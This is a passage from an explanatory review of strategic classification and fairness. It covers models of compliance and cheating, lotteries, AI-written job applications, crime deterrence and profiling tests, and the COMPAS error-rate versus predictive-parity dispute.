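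The harm comes from the higher cutoff. Hu and colleagues note that a college can prevent it by keeping the same cutoff when it introduces the subsidy. They also show that everyone can sometimes be better off if manipulation is impossible. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 75, banning preparation would let the college use a cutoff of 60 and make no errors. The average payoff would rise from 0.35 to 0.40 in group A and from 0.30 to 0.40 in group B, although some unqualified members of group A would lose their places.

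Subsidies for genuine improvement work differently. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies decision-makers who can tell people how to earn a favourable decision by genuinely improving. A subsidy in this model lowers the cost of improving but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, the costs that people bear fall towards zero in both groups, and so does the difference between the groups. A designer who wants to help a disadvantaged group therefore needs to know whether its money will pay for improvement or manipulation, since a subsidised tutor, for example, may teach algebra, test tricks or both.

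### Comply, cheat or abstain

Real people can often game a classifier instead of improving. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty extend their model to let each person comply, cheat or abstain (do neither). Cheaters send a better signal than abstainers, but neither group complies, and the designer values them equally.

Let S₁, Sₓ and S₀ be the chances of a favourable decision for a complier, a cheater and an abstainer. Cheating costs a fraction κ of what complying would cost the same person. With stakes r and a cost of compliance c, the expected payoffs are

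comply: r × S₁ − c

cheat: r × Sₓ − κ × c

abstain: r × S₀.

Under an ordinary positive threshold, people with low costs comply. Cheating becomes better than complying when c is above r × (S₁ − Sₓ)/(1 − κ), and abstaining becomes better than cheating when c is above r × (Sₓ − S₀)/κ. Anyone whose cost lies between these two values cheats. Nobody's does if

κ ≥ (Sₓ − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀).

The right-hand side is the benefit of cheating as a fraction of the benefit of complying. If that fraction is 60%, for instance, nobody cheats as long as cheating costs at least 60% as much as complying.

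In one of Penn and Patty's examples, cheating is almost as effective as complying and costs much less. Signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for abstainers, 1.75 for cheaters and 2 for compliers. The stakes are 3, the cost of complying has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and cheating costs 40% as much. Under the most accurate single cutoff, 1.11, cheating brings 89% of the benefit of complying, so 65% of people comply and nearly all the rest cheat. If cheating were impossible, 98% would comply under the same cutoff. In models of pure manipulation, gaming distorts signals and wastes money, but here it also leads a third of the population to stop complying.

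### Why the best rule may single out the middle

When people can cheat, the best rule may need more than one cutoff. Penn and Patty prove that it needs at most two if the signal distributions for compliers, cheaters and abstainers share a mathematical form, as bell curves with equal spreads do. The designer weighs how approving each signal would affect the three groups. With three such distributions, the net gain from approval can change sign twice as the signal rises, so the best rule may approve only a middle band of signals or refuse only a middle band.

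The table compares a single cutoff with a two-cutoff rule in two of the paper's examples. In the second example, the stakes are 4, costs have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, cheating costs 60% as much as complying, and cheaters' signals are centred on 1.5. The best single-cutoff rule in that example is a negative threshold.

| | Example 1, single cutoff | Example 1, refuse the middle | Example 2, single cutoff | Example 2, approve the middle |
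|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that get a favourable decision | Above 1.11 | Below −0.04 or above 1.28 | Below −1.5 | 0.85 to 1.08 |
| Chance for a complier | 81% | 78% | Almost 0 | 5% |
| Chance for a cheater | 74% | 72% | Almost 0 | 8% |
| Chance for an abstainer | 13% | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| Compliance | 65% | 63% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Cheating | 35% | 21% | Almost 0 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 62% | 87% | 88% |

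In the first example, refusing the middle band reduces cheating because abstainers have a good chance of approval, so they have less reason to fake a signal. This improves accuracy slightly, since the rule correctly refuses 42% of abstainers but only 28% of cheaters. The people who stop cheating do not start complying, and compliance falls by two points. A designer who wanted to maximize compliance would instead use a stricter single cutoff of about 1.88. That would raise compliance to 69%, the most any rule can achieve in this example, but lower accuracy to 55%.

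In the second example, the designer encourages cheating. A cheater's signal is more likely than a complier's to fall in the middle band, so some people who might have complied cheat instead. The rule refuses nearly everyone, which is usually the correct decision because few people comply.

Penn and Patty searched numerically for the most accurate two-cutoff rules and confirmed that each one they found beats every single-cutoff rule. They did not prove that these rules are the best possible. The gains are small, about 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points before rounding.

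The second example also depends on the questionable assumption that people who enjoy complying enjoy cheating 60% as much. This follows from setting the cost of cheating at a fixed fraction of the cost of complying. It matters because more than half of the example's cheaters have a negative cost of compliance, so they would comply sincerely. If they got no satisfaction from cheating, more of them would comply, and the middle-band rule would be only 84% accurate, worse than the negative threshold. The first example avoids this problem because everyone with a negative cost complies under both rules.

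Rules like these would be hard to defend in public, for the same reasons as negative thresholds. Penn and Patty suggest that a designer could get similar effects from a more familiar rule, such as a cutoff combined with a lottery for scarce places.

### Random cutoffs, fair effort and secrecy

Lotteries may also make a rule fairer to individuals. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that when people can pay to improve their signals, a fixed cutoff violates the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. With a cutoff of 75 in the college example, an applicant from group A with a true score of 55 can just afford to reach it, so they spend heavily and get in. An applicant from the same group with a true score of 54 can't afford to reach it, so they spend nothing and are rejected.

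If the college instead draws the cutoff at random between 70 and 80, one point of true score changes an applicant's chance of admission by at most 10 percentage points. Zuo and Khalili show how to find the most accurate lottery that keeps such differences within a chosen limit. But the unfairness they correct is smaller than it looks, because the successful applicant gave up almost as much to get in as admission is worth, and so is hardly better off than the rejected one. Their basic lottery also does not change the difference in costs between groups. They can also equalise the groups' acceptance rates, but only by giving each group its own lottery.

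In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) focus on the effort a rule encourages. In their model, an outside party such as a regulator decides which features people should improve. For example, a lender might reward applicants for having several credit cards, although taking out more cards does not make anyone more creditworthy. The rule's designer must keep the gap in desirable effort between groups below a set limit, which can reduce accuracy.

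Efthymiou and colleagues derive upper bounds on that loss and test the tradeoff on real datasets, using assumed values for the effort people must make. In an income dataset split by age, country and education, the limit caused the largest loss when groups were disadvantaged in the features the regulator wanted people to improve. Requiring equal encouragement may therefore cause the largest loss where a regulator has most reason to require it.

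Hardt and colleagues argue that designers can't rely on keeping their rules secret, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dilemma for designers who must satisfy a fairness constraint. If designers publish the constraint, advantaged people can exploit it and leave a wider gap between groups than if there were no constraint. The model predicts that designers who hide it will accept fewer qualified people. Lv and colleagues propose that designers compromise by publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies.

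### AI-written job applications

Generative AI has made one signal, the tailored cover letter, much easier to produce. Writing one used to take time and skill, but a language model can now do it in seconds. In Penn and Patty's model, this lowers κ, the relative cost of cheating, although using such a tool need not be dishonest. The next table shows what a lower κ does in their first example if the designer keeps the cutoff at 1.11.

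| Cost of cheating, as a share of the cost of complying | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0% |
| 80% | 87% | 12% |
| 60% | 71% | 29% |
| 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 61% | 39% |
| 0% | 59% | 41% |

Most of the drop in compliance happens soon after cheating becomes worthwhile. Once the cost of cheating falls to 40% of the cost of complying, making cheating free lowers compliance by only another six percentage points, because half of this population would comply without any incentive.

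Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A well-written proposal could help them choose. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Galdin and Silbert, finds that tailored proposals signalled workers' ability before language models became common, and that the models disrupted this signal.

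Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform when it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between tailored letters and employer callbacks fell by 52%, and the drop was larger among experienced employers. An earlier version of the paper reports that weaker writers' letters improved most and that access to the tool made callbacks more likely.

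*Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models help weaker applicants most, but the better letters did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about his research, Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can make applications a weaker signal of skill under some conditions and a stronger one under others. For example, if skilled people benefit more from the tool than unskilled people do, their applications could stand out more than before.

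These studies show that a signal can quickly lose much of its value, but they do not test the model's more worrying prediction, that fewer people will acquire skills once they can easily imitate them. Cui and colleagues also find that employers, instead of keeping their old rule as the table assumes, relied more on workers' past jobs on the platform. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers do not have one, so the change may make it harder for them to get their first job.

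## When does treating groups alike also produce the most compliance?

A designer who wants accuracy can gain by encouraging one group to comply and discouraging another, but one who wants compliance has no reason to discourage either group, at least if people cannot cheat. For the two groups that the most accurate rules pushed to 85% and 13% compliance, the cutoff that maximizes compliance is 0.5 for both, and 92% of the lower-cost group and 88% of the higher-cost group would comply. This rule satisfies error-rate balance even though the designer has no interest in fairness.

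Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* that this holds generally when signals depend only on what people do. In their model, a society chooses a rule for convicting people solely to minimise crime.

### Why one cutoff suits every group

In the model, each person commits a crime or stays innocent. Crime brings a reward, and a conviction brings a penalty. People who stay innocent get an outside option, such as income from a legal job. The groups can differ in all three. For example, one group may have worse job prospects. The court sees each person's group and a score for the evidence against them. Guilty people tend to have higher scores, but among the guilty, and among the innocent, scores do not depend on group.

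The compliance formula applies here, with acquittal as the favourable decision. The stakes are the penalty, the cost of compliance is the reward minus the outside option, and the incentive gap is the chance of conviction for the guilty minus the chance for the innocent.

The court can set a separate rule for each group, so it minimises total crime by minimising crime within each one. Crime falls as the incentive gap widens, so the court wants the widest gap it can get. Convicting people with a given score widens the gap if the guilty are more likely than the innocent to have that score, and narrows it if they are less likely. The best rule is therefore to convict whenever

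P(score if guilty) ≥ P(score if innocent).

This condition does not depend on rewards, penalties or job prospects, so every group has the same best cutoff and the same error rates. Crime rates can still differ, because the same gap deters fewer people in a group with worse outside options.

### Strength of evidence or probability of guilt?

A court that took behaviour as given and wanted accurate verdicts would instead estimate each defendant's probability of guilt and convict everyone above a common cutoff, like the single risk cutoff in the bail study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. That probability depends on the evidence and on the group's crime rate, so the court would convict members of a high-crime group on weaker evidence.

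Jung and colleagues accept that a group's crime rate helps predict whether a member is guilty. But no individual controls that rate, so using it punishes people partly for what others do and distorts their incentives.

The tax example shows the difference. Suppose the authority examines every return and fines the taxpayer 1,000 if the evidence of under-reporting is strong enough. Evidence scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest taxpayers and 2 for under-reporters. As before, the cost of honest reporting is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 for employees and from 0 to 2,000 for the self-employed.

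Under an evidence rule, the authority fines everyone with a score above 1, where the two curves cross. Under a probability rule, it fines everyone who is more likely than not to have under-reported, and updates its estimates as behaviour changes. Once behaviour settles, the cutoff is 1.33 for employees and 0.64 for the self-employed.

| Rule and group | Report honestly | Risk of a fine if honest | Risk of a fine if under-reporting | Accuracy |
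|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rule, employees | 68% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Evidence rule, self-employed | 34% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Probability rule, employees | 66% | 9% | 75% | 85% |
| Probability rule, self-employed | 33% | 26% | 91% | 86% |

The probability rule is slightly more accurate, but fewer people in both groups report honestly under it. Employees risk less by cheating, and the self-employed gain less by being honest because the authority often fines them anyway. Compliance falls by only about two percentage points, but fairness suffers much more, since an honest self-employed person is almost three times as likely to be fined as an honest employee.

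The evidence rule also has a serious drawback, since it fines 16% of honest taxpayers. Raising the shared cutoff to 2 would reduce this to 2%, but honest reporting would fall to 48% among employees and 24% among the self-employed. Error rates stay equal across groups at any shared cutoff, but a designer who weighs wrongful punishment against compliance may prefer a different cutoff for each group. If many members of a group would be honest anyway, that group has more innocent people to protect, which is a reason to require stronger evidence.

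Nurhan and Short (2026), in *Modelling crime response to deterrence*, show that minimising crime alone can lead to many more innocent people being punished. In one of their simulations, the judge lowers the probability of guilt needed for a conviction from 56% to 19%, which reduces the crime rate by about one percentage point but raises the share of innocent people who are punished from 2% to more than 15%. Minimising crime alone also favours the harshest possible penalties. Nurhan and Short therefore add a term for the punishment of innocent people to the goal.

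### When the evidence is noisier for one group

The result also depends on evidence being equally informative about every group. Suppose the two groups are the same size, but the average scores of honest and dishonest people are one standard deviation apart among the self-employed and still two apart among employees. The widest possible incentive gap is then 0.38 for the self-employed and 0.68 for employees. The table compares the rule that maximises honest reporting with two rules that meet a fairness requirement.

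| Rule | Employees who report honestly | Self-employed who report honestly | Risk of a fine for an honest employee | Risk of a fine for an honest self-employed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most honest reporting | 68% | 19% | 16% | 31% |
| Equal risk of a fine for honest people | 68% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Equal incentive gaps | 38% | 19% | 1% | 31% |

Equalising the incentive gaps reduces compliance by far the most. The authority cannot strengthen incentives for the self-employed, so it has to weaken them for employees. Equalising the risk for honest people lowers compliance by only about one percentage point. Jung and colleagues prove that this ranking holds whenever the noise has the same general shape in both groups but is larger in one group, relative to the effect of guilt. Under the same condition, equalising the risk for guilty people also leads to less crime than equalising the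 gaps.

The shape of the noise also matters. In another of their examples, the noise is skewed in opposite directions in the two groups, but the widest possible incentive gap is the same for both. The rule that minimises crime then gives both groups the same incentives but different error rates. Nurhan and Short find that when groups differ in their evidence or in how often police investigate them, equal false positive rates generally do not minimise crime. In their model, equalising both error rates is also generally impossible.

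A government might instead want equal crime rates. If the evidence were equally informative for both groups, the tax authority could equalise the rates only by weakening its rule for employees until just 34% of them were honest, which would not help the self-employed. Jung and colleagues show that equalising crime rates also minimises crime if the widest possible gap for each group happens to produce the same crime rate. Equal crime rates can be compatible with low crime if the evidence is much better for the group that is harder to deter. In practice, the evidence seems more likely to be worse for the self-employed, because their income is often harder to verify.

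Unequal error rates can therefore help diagnose a problem. Jung and colleagues argue that if people respond to incentives but error rates differ between groups, then either the rule does not minimise crime or the authorities differ in how, or how often, they collect evidence about each group. In the second case, they suggest correcting the evidence collection before placing a fairness constraint on the rule.

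### Police who choose whom to search

Courts see only the cases that police bring them, and police cannot search everyone. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, model how police and drivers respond to one another. Police maximise the number of successful searches minus the cost of searching. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying drugs against the risk of being searched.

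Suppose a driver who carries drugs gains 1 if police don't search them and loses 4 if they do. Drivers are indifferent between carrying and not carrying when police search 20% of them. Drivers in another group lose only 3 if caught, perhaps because a conviction would harm them less, so they are indifferent at a search rate of 25%. If drivers in one group carried drugs more often, police would concentrate on that group until carrying became less attractive. In equilibrium, the *hit rate*, which is the share of searches that find something, is the same in both groups, although police search the second group more often.

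This suggests a test for prejudice. If police are equally willing to search both groups, hit rates should be equal, even if search rates differ. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that police search its members even when success is less likely.

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to about 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. In the first part of that period, 80% of the drivers police searched were Black, compared with 18% of drivers on the road. But police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, which is consistent with no prejudice between these groups. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which indicates prejudice under the model, although the sample included only 97 such searches. The police were also already facing legal action over racial profiling, so the data may not reflect earlier practice.

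Even police without prejudice can search innocent people in one group more often than in another. In the example above, a driver with no drugs has a 25% chance of a search in one group and 20% in the other. Jung and colleagues model such police alongside a court that wants to minimise crime. They find that the court's best rule still gives equal error rates among the people police search, but innocent members of the group that police search more often are more likely to be convicted.

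### The problem of finding marginal cases

The Maryland study uses an *outcome test*, an approach associated with the economist Gary Becker. Outcome tests check whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to each group by comparing the results of its decisions across groups. The test should compare marginal cases, which only just met the standard, but researchers usually observe only averages, which can mislead.

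For example, suppose police search every driver with at least a 20% chance of carrying drugs. In one group, all the drivers they search have exactly a 20% chance. In the other, half have a 20% chance and half have a 60% chance. The hit rates are 20% and 40%, even though police apply the same standard to both groups. This is the problem of *inframarginality*. Knowles and colleagues avoid it because everyone police search in their equilibrium is equally likely to carry drugs, but that conclusion depends on their model. Dharmapala's *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence* allows for offenders whom police never observe and for two levels of offence. Under those assumptions, the Maryland data are consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice.

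*Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2021) studies marginal searches directly. At a given place and time, it is largely chance which Texas Highway Patrol trooper stops a speeding driver. Troopers search about 1% of the drivers they stop, but some search far more often than others. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so the marginal search was about as productive as the average one. If troopers had searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more would have had lower hit rates. The result therefore suggests that troopers could not tell which of the drivers they might search were most likely to carry contraband.

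Compared with white drivers stopped at similar places and times, Black drivers were about 160% more likely to be searched and Hispanic drivers about 70% more likely. Searches of Black drivers were 15% less likely to find contraband, and searches of Hispanic drivers 30% less likely. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers could find more contraband with the same total number of searches if they searched all groups at the same rate. They acknowledge that troopers might respond to such a policy in unexpected ways.

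Jung and colleagues raise a different objection to outcome tests. A test of marginal cases checks for a common cutoff on the probability of guilt, which is the wrong standard if the goal is to minimise crime. They propose comparing error rates instead, because this doesn't require finding marginal cases. But calculating error rates involves knowing which acquitted defendants were guilty, and courts rarely find this out.

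### Which group responds more?

The searches that find the most contraband may not deter the most crime. Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, defines fair policing as searching both groups at the same rate and works out when forcing police to be fairer would reduce crime.

The deciding quantity is how many crimes one more search would prevent in each group. If police move a search from group A to group B, crime rises in A and falls in B. Total crime therefore falls only if

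crimes prevented by one more search in B > crimes prevented by one more search in A.

Whether treating groups alike also produces the most compliance depends on how many people are close to indifferent about committing a crime, not on how many commit one. A group may have a high crime rate because many of its members would offend almost regardless of the risk, so more searches would deter little crime.

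In the next table, groups A and B are the same size, and police can search 20% of people overall. If they search both groups equally, the crime rate is 30% in A and 10% in B. Police who want successful searches shift searches from B to A until the hit rates are equal.

| | A responds less | A responds more |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in A's crime rate if police search 10% more of its members | 5 points | 10 points |
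| Fall in B's crime rate if police search 10% more of its members | 10 points | 5 points |
| Search rates that equalise hit rates | 33% in A, 7% in B | 33% in A, 7% in B |
| Overall crime rate with equal search rates | 20% | 20% |
| Overall crime rate with equal hit rates | 23% | 17% |

The crime rates under equal searching are the same in both columns, and so are the search rates that police choose. But profiling raises crime in one case and lowers it in the other, and police could not tell from the hit rates which case they were in. The same problem appears in Jung and colleagues' work. Under certain assumptions, police who pursue successful searches divide their effort in the way that minimises crime if extra searches have diminishing returns, and maximises it if the returns are increasing.

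Equal search rates are not necessarily the best policy either. When A responds less, police could reduce overall crime to 17.5% by searching 30% of B, the group with less crime, and 10% of A.

In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Harcourt argues that profiling may increase crime because the profiled group is probably less responsive. He repeats the argument in a blog post, *Minority Report* (2011), but admits that "we have no idea about the comparative responsiveness of different groups". He calls it a reasonable guess that a group with more crime responds less, since whatever leads its members to offend, such as a lack of legal work, probably also makes them harder to deter.

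Harcourt expresses responsiveness as an *elasticity*, the percentage fall in crime for each 1% increase in policing. Profiling can reduce total crime even if the profiled group has the lower elasticity. In the right-hand column of the table, when police search both groups equally, a 1% increase in searches reduces crime by 0.67% in A and 1% in B. Profiling A still reduces total crime, because 0.67% of a 30% crime rate is more than 1% of a 10% rate. Starting from equal search rates, shifting searches towards A increases total crime only if A's elasticity multiplied by its crime rate is less than the same product for B.

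Harcourt's condition is more useful once police have equalised hit rates. Crime rates are then equal, and A's search rate is higher, so a 1% increase in policing takes more searches per person in A than in B. If A's elasticity is no higher than B's, each extra search in A prevents less crime than one in B, and moving some searches back to B would reduce crime. Profiling can therefore reduce crime at first, but continuing until hit rates are equal can push crime back up.

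The relative size of the groups matters less than Shalizi suggests in a review of the book. Shalizi argues that it matters because profiling a minority makes the larger group less likely to face a search. But moving 100 searches away from a larger group lowers each member's risk by less while affecting more people. For small changes, these two effects cancel out, leaving only the difference in crimes prevented per search.

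### What is known about responsiveness?

The little evidence available does not clearly support Harcourt's guess. *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles 2005) argues that if members of a high-crime group vary more than members of another group in how much they would gain from crime, fewer of them are close to indifferent about committing it, so the group responds less to searches. If they vary less, the group responds more. Persico used reported earnings as a proxy for what people give up by turning to crime. According to Dominitz and Knowles, his results suggest that members of the high-crime group vary less. In that case, making search rates slightly more equal would increase crime.

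This evidence is indirect and assumes that people differ only in their legal earning opportunities. Reported earnings may also be a poor guide to what offenders could earn legally. Harcourt notes in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches do not measure how groups compare in offending or elasticity. Moskos, another reviewer, finds the book's argument about deterrence more intriguing as theory than as practice.

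The same uncertainty affects tests for prejudice. Dominitz and Knowles show that unprejudiced police who want to minimise crime would equalise the number of crimes prevented by one more search across groups, rather than hit rates. If the high-crime group is more responsive to searches, such police might search it more often even though its hit rate is lower. If it is less responsive, searching it more often despite a lower hit rate would be evidence of prejudice, under some further assumptions about how the gains from crime are distributed.

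Drivers may also hardly respond to the risk of a search. In 2014, Texas moved many troopers to its border region in a well-publicised operation. Stops and searches there rose sharply, but Feigenberg and Miller found little change in the hit rate, which suggests that few people stopped carrying contraband. If so, differences in responsiveness matter little on these roads, and profiling does little to prevent or cause crime. The finding may not extend to tax audits or criminal trials, because a driver who faces about a 1% chance of a search after a stop may not notice if that chance doubles.

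## Does the impossibility theorem survive when compliance rates respond to the rule?

The court in Jung and colleagues' model satisfies error-rate balance, but crime rates still differ between groups, so predictive parity fails. When behaviour is fixed, a 2016 theorem rules out satisfying both criteria in almost all cases. If compliance rates respond to the rule, a designer may be able to satisfy both.

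### The COMPAS dispute in numbers

COMPAS risk scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared Broward County defendants' scores with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed the same records for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
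|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Did not reoffend, among those rated low risk | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates in the second and third rows. The developer, Northpointe (later equivant), relied on predictive parity in its *Response to ProPublica*, and the groups are close on that measure, in the fourth row. ProPublica's account of its method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), gives the same two figures. The last row follows from the others and shows a slightly wider gap, so COMPAS is further from meeting the stricter version of predictive parity, which covers both labels.

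ProPublica replied that the scores may serve judges well but look very different to defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labels as future criminals. Judges want to know how far to trust a label, which depends on predictive values, while defendants who will not reoffend want to know their chance of getting the wrong label, which is an error rate.

Chouldechova shows what the error rates could mean for defendants by imagining a policy that gives everyone labeled higher-risk a longer sentence. If the label added 12 months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8.

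### Why both criteria cannot hold at once

The conflict is easiest to see with odds. If π is a group's compliance rate, its odds of compliance are π/(1 − π). A decision changes those odds as follows:

odds after a favourable decision = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

odds after an unfavourable decision = π/(1 − π) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

Error-rate balance makes the last fraction in each line the same for both groups. If the compliance rates differ, the odds differ before the decision, and multiplying them by the same number cannot make them equal. For COMPAS, compliance means not reoffending, and the low-risk label is the favourable decision. If everyone were scored with the error rates COMPAS has for white defendants, Black defendants labelled higher-risk would have a 70% chance of reoffending, compared with 59% for white defendants with the same label.

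Chouldechova derives an equivalent formula. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the two groups reoffend at the same rate, a score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also have equal averages for the two groups' reoffenders and equal averages for their non-reoffenders.

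There is also a partial exception for rules that never approve a non-complier, because every favourable decision then goes to a complier, whatever the group's compliance rate. Patty and Penn describe a hiring test with three results, where only qualified people can get the top result and only unqualified people can get the bottom one. An employer who hires only people with the top result can satisfy error-rate balance and give a job offer the same meaning in both groups. A rejection would still mean different things in the two groups, because some qualified people get the middle result.

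A mistake in ProPublica's data shows how differently the two criteria depend on the compliance rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the data included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffense rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. The reoffense rates of 51% and 39% in the table come from the uncorrected data, so they are probably too high.

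### Steering the groups towards equal rates

The odds formula still holds when people respond to a rule, with π as the compliance rate after they have adjusted, so the theorem survives. But equal compliance rates, one of the theorem's exceptions, no longer depend only on chance, because the rule now affects them.

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) ask whether an employer can steer two groups of workers to equal productivity in the long run and then treat them fairly, with equal hiring rates, error rates and predictive values.

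In Somerstep and colleagues' model, an employer who can set only one cutoff per group cannot both close a skill gap and equalize error rates. Suppose both groups start with the same skills, but training costs more in one of them. To close the resulting skill gap, the employer has to give that group a stronger incentive, which requires a different cutoff. But the error rates are equal only if both groups face the same cutoff. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the same problem arises if training costs are equal but one group starts with higher skills.

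The employer has more options if it can weigh many skills separately. Some skills respond to training, and the weights on those skills determine how much workers invest in it. Other skills are fixed, so changing their weights alters the error rates without affecting anyone's training. If there are enough skills of both kinds, the employer can use the weights on the trainable skills to equalise productivity and the weights on the fixed skills to equalise errors. If there are too few, there may be no rule that does both.

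Somerstep and colleagues suggest that this could close historical gaps without unequal treatment. But in their model, "equal treatment" means equal results, such as equal error rates. The employer puts different weights on the same skill depending on the worker's group, so two applicants with identical interviews can have different chances of getting a job. The employer must also know how workers will respond. In a simulation where the employer knew this, the method met the fairness requirements almost exactly for the workers used to design the rule, but less exactly for new ones.

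### Equalising errors first and compliance second

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty let the designer change the stakes as well as the rule. They prove that the designer can then always satisfy error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives at once. Aligned incentives means that the designer does not push compliance below its sincere level. The tax example can illustrate the proof's two steps.

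As before, honest reporting costs employees between 0 and 1,000 and the self-employed between 0 and 2,000. The authority fines people if the evidence against them is strong enough, and it has better evidence about employees. Among employees, 84% of honest people and 16% of cheats look honest. Among the self-employed, the figures are 69% and 31%.

The first step equalises the error rates by randomising decisions about employees. The authority spares a random 78% of employees who look honest and a random 22% of those who look dishonest. It therefore spares 69% of honest employees and 31% of dishonest ones, the same rates as for the self-employed. This step does not depend on how many people comply, so the authority can complete it before considering behaviour.

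The second step equalises compliance by changing the fine. The incentive gap is now 0.38 in both groups, but costs are twice as high among the self-employed, so the authority doubles their fine.

| | Fine (employees, self-employed) | Report honestly | Risk of a fine if honest | Honest, among those spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 and 1,000 | 68% and 19% | 16% and 31% | 92% and 35% |
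| After equalising errors | 1,000 and 1,000 | 38% and 19% | 31% and 31% | 58% and 35% |
| After equalising compliance | 1,000 and 2,000 | 38% and 38% | 31% and 31% | 58% and 58% |

Both criteria now hold, but the authority has made its evidence about employees less useful, and its accuracy for them has fallen from 84% to 69%. If the groups are the same size, overall compliance has fallen from 44% to 38%. Raising both groups to 68% compliance, the rate employees started with, would require fines of about 1,780 for employees and 3,570 for the self-employed. An honest self-employed person would then lose an average of 1,100 to mistaken fines, up from about 310.

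Penn and Patty say they chose their construction because it is easy to analyse, and they do not recommend it for any particular use. Their formula for the first step discards more information than necessary. Here it would spare 78% of honest people and 50% of cheats in both groups, reducing the incentive gap from 0.38 to 0.28.

### Three examples and a fourth criterion

Penn and Patty's fourth criterion is *equal stakes*, which the doubled fine violates. With equal error rates and equal stakes r, people in both groups gain the same amount from complying, r × incentive gap. Predictive parity then requires that the same share of each group have compliance costs at or below that amount.

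All four criteria can therefore hold at the same time only if the curves meet at a cost of zero or more. If they meet only at a negative cost, the designer has to reverse the stakes so that complying leaves people worse off. If one group's costs are higher across the whole range, the curves never meet. Penn and Patty give an example of each case, with costs that follow bell curves.

| | Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y (mean, standard deviation) | Sincere compliance (X, Y) | Where the curves meet | Compliance in Penn and Patty's solution |
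|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Nowhere | 50% in both, with unequal stakes |
| Example 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | At a cost of 2 | 84% in both, with equal stakes |
| Example 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50%, 84% | At a cost of −2 | 16% in both, with equal stakes |

In the first example, group X's stakes are zero, so decisions have no consequences for its members and they comply at their sincere rate of 50%. Group Y's stakes are large enough to raise its compliance from 16% to 50%. In the second, equal stakes raise compliance to 84% in both groups, so all four criteria hold. In the third, the designer can keep the stakes equal only by discouraging compliance, which falls from 50% to 16% in group X and from 84% to 16% in group Y. Unequal stakes would do far better, since both groups would comply at 84% if group Y's stakes were zero and group X's were high enough.

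For bell-curve costs, we can tell the last two cases apart by comparing how varied costs are in each group. The curves meet at a positive cost if the group with lower sincere compliance has less varied costs. Once the incentive is large enough, most of that group complies, while the more varied group still contains people with very high costs.

Penn and Patty point out that all four criteria can hold for a wide range of cost distributions, since a small change in costs usually shifts the crossing point only slightly. But the required stakes can be very large. If group X's costs had a standard deviation of 1.1 in the second example, the curves would meet at a cost of 11, and with an incentive gap of 0.5, the stakes would have to be 22.

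Exact equality may also be too strict a test. With the same incentive gap and stakes of 12 for both groups, more than 99.8% of each group would comply in all three examples. Predictive parity would nearly hold, even where Penn and Patty prove that it cannot hold exactly. But if the true positive rate were 0.8, a fifth of compliers would still get the unfavourable decision and lose 12 each, far more than almost anyone's cost of complying. The size of the stakes may therefore matter more in practice than whether the two curves meet.

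### Positive stakes for both groups

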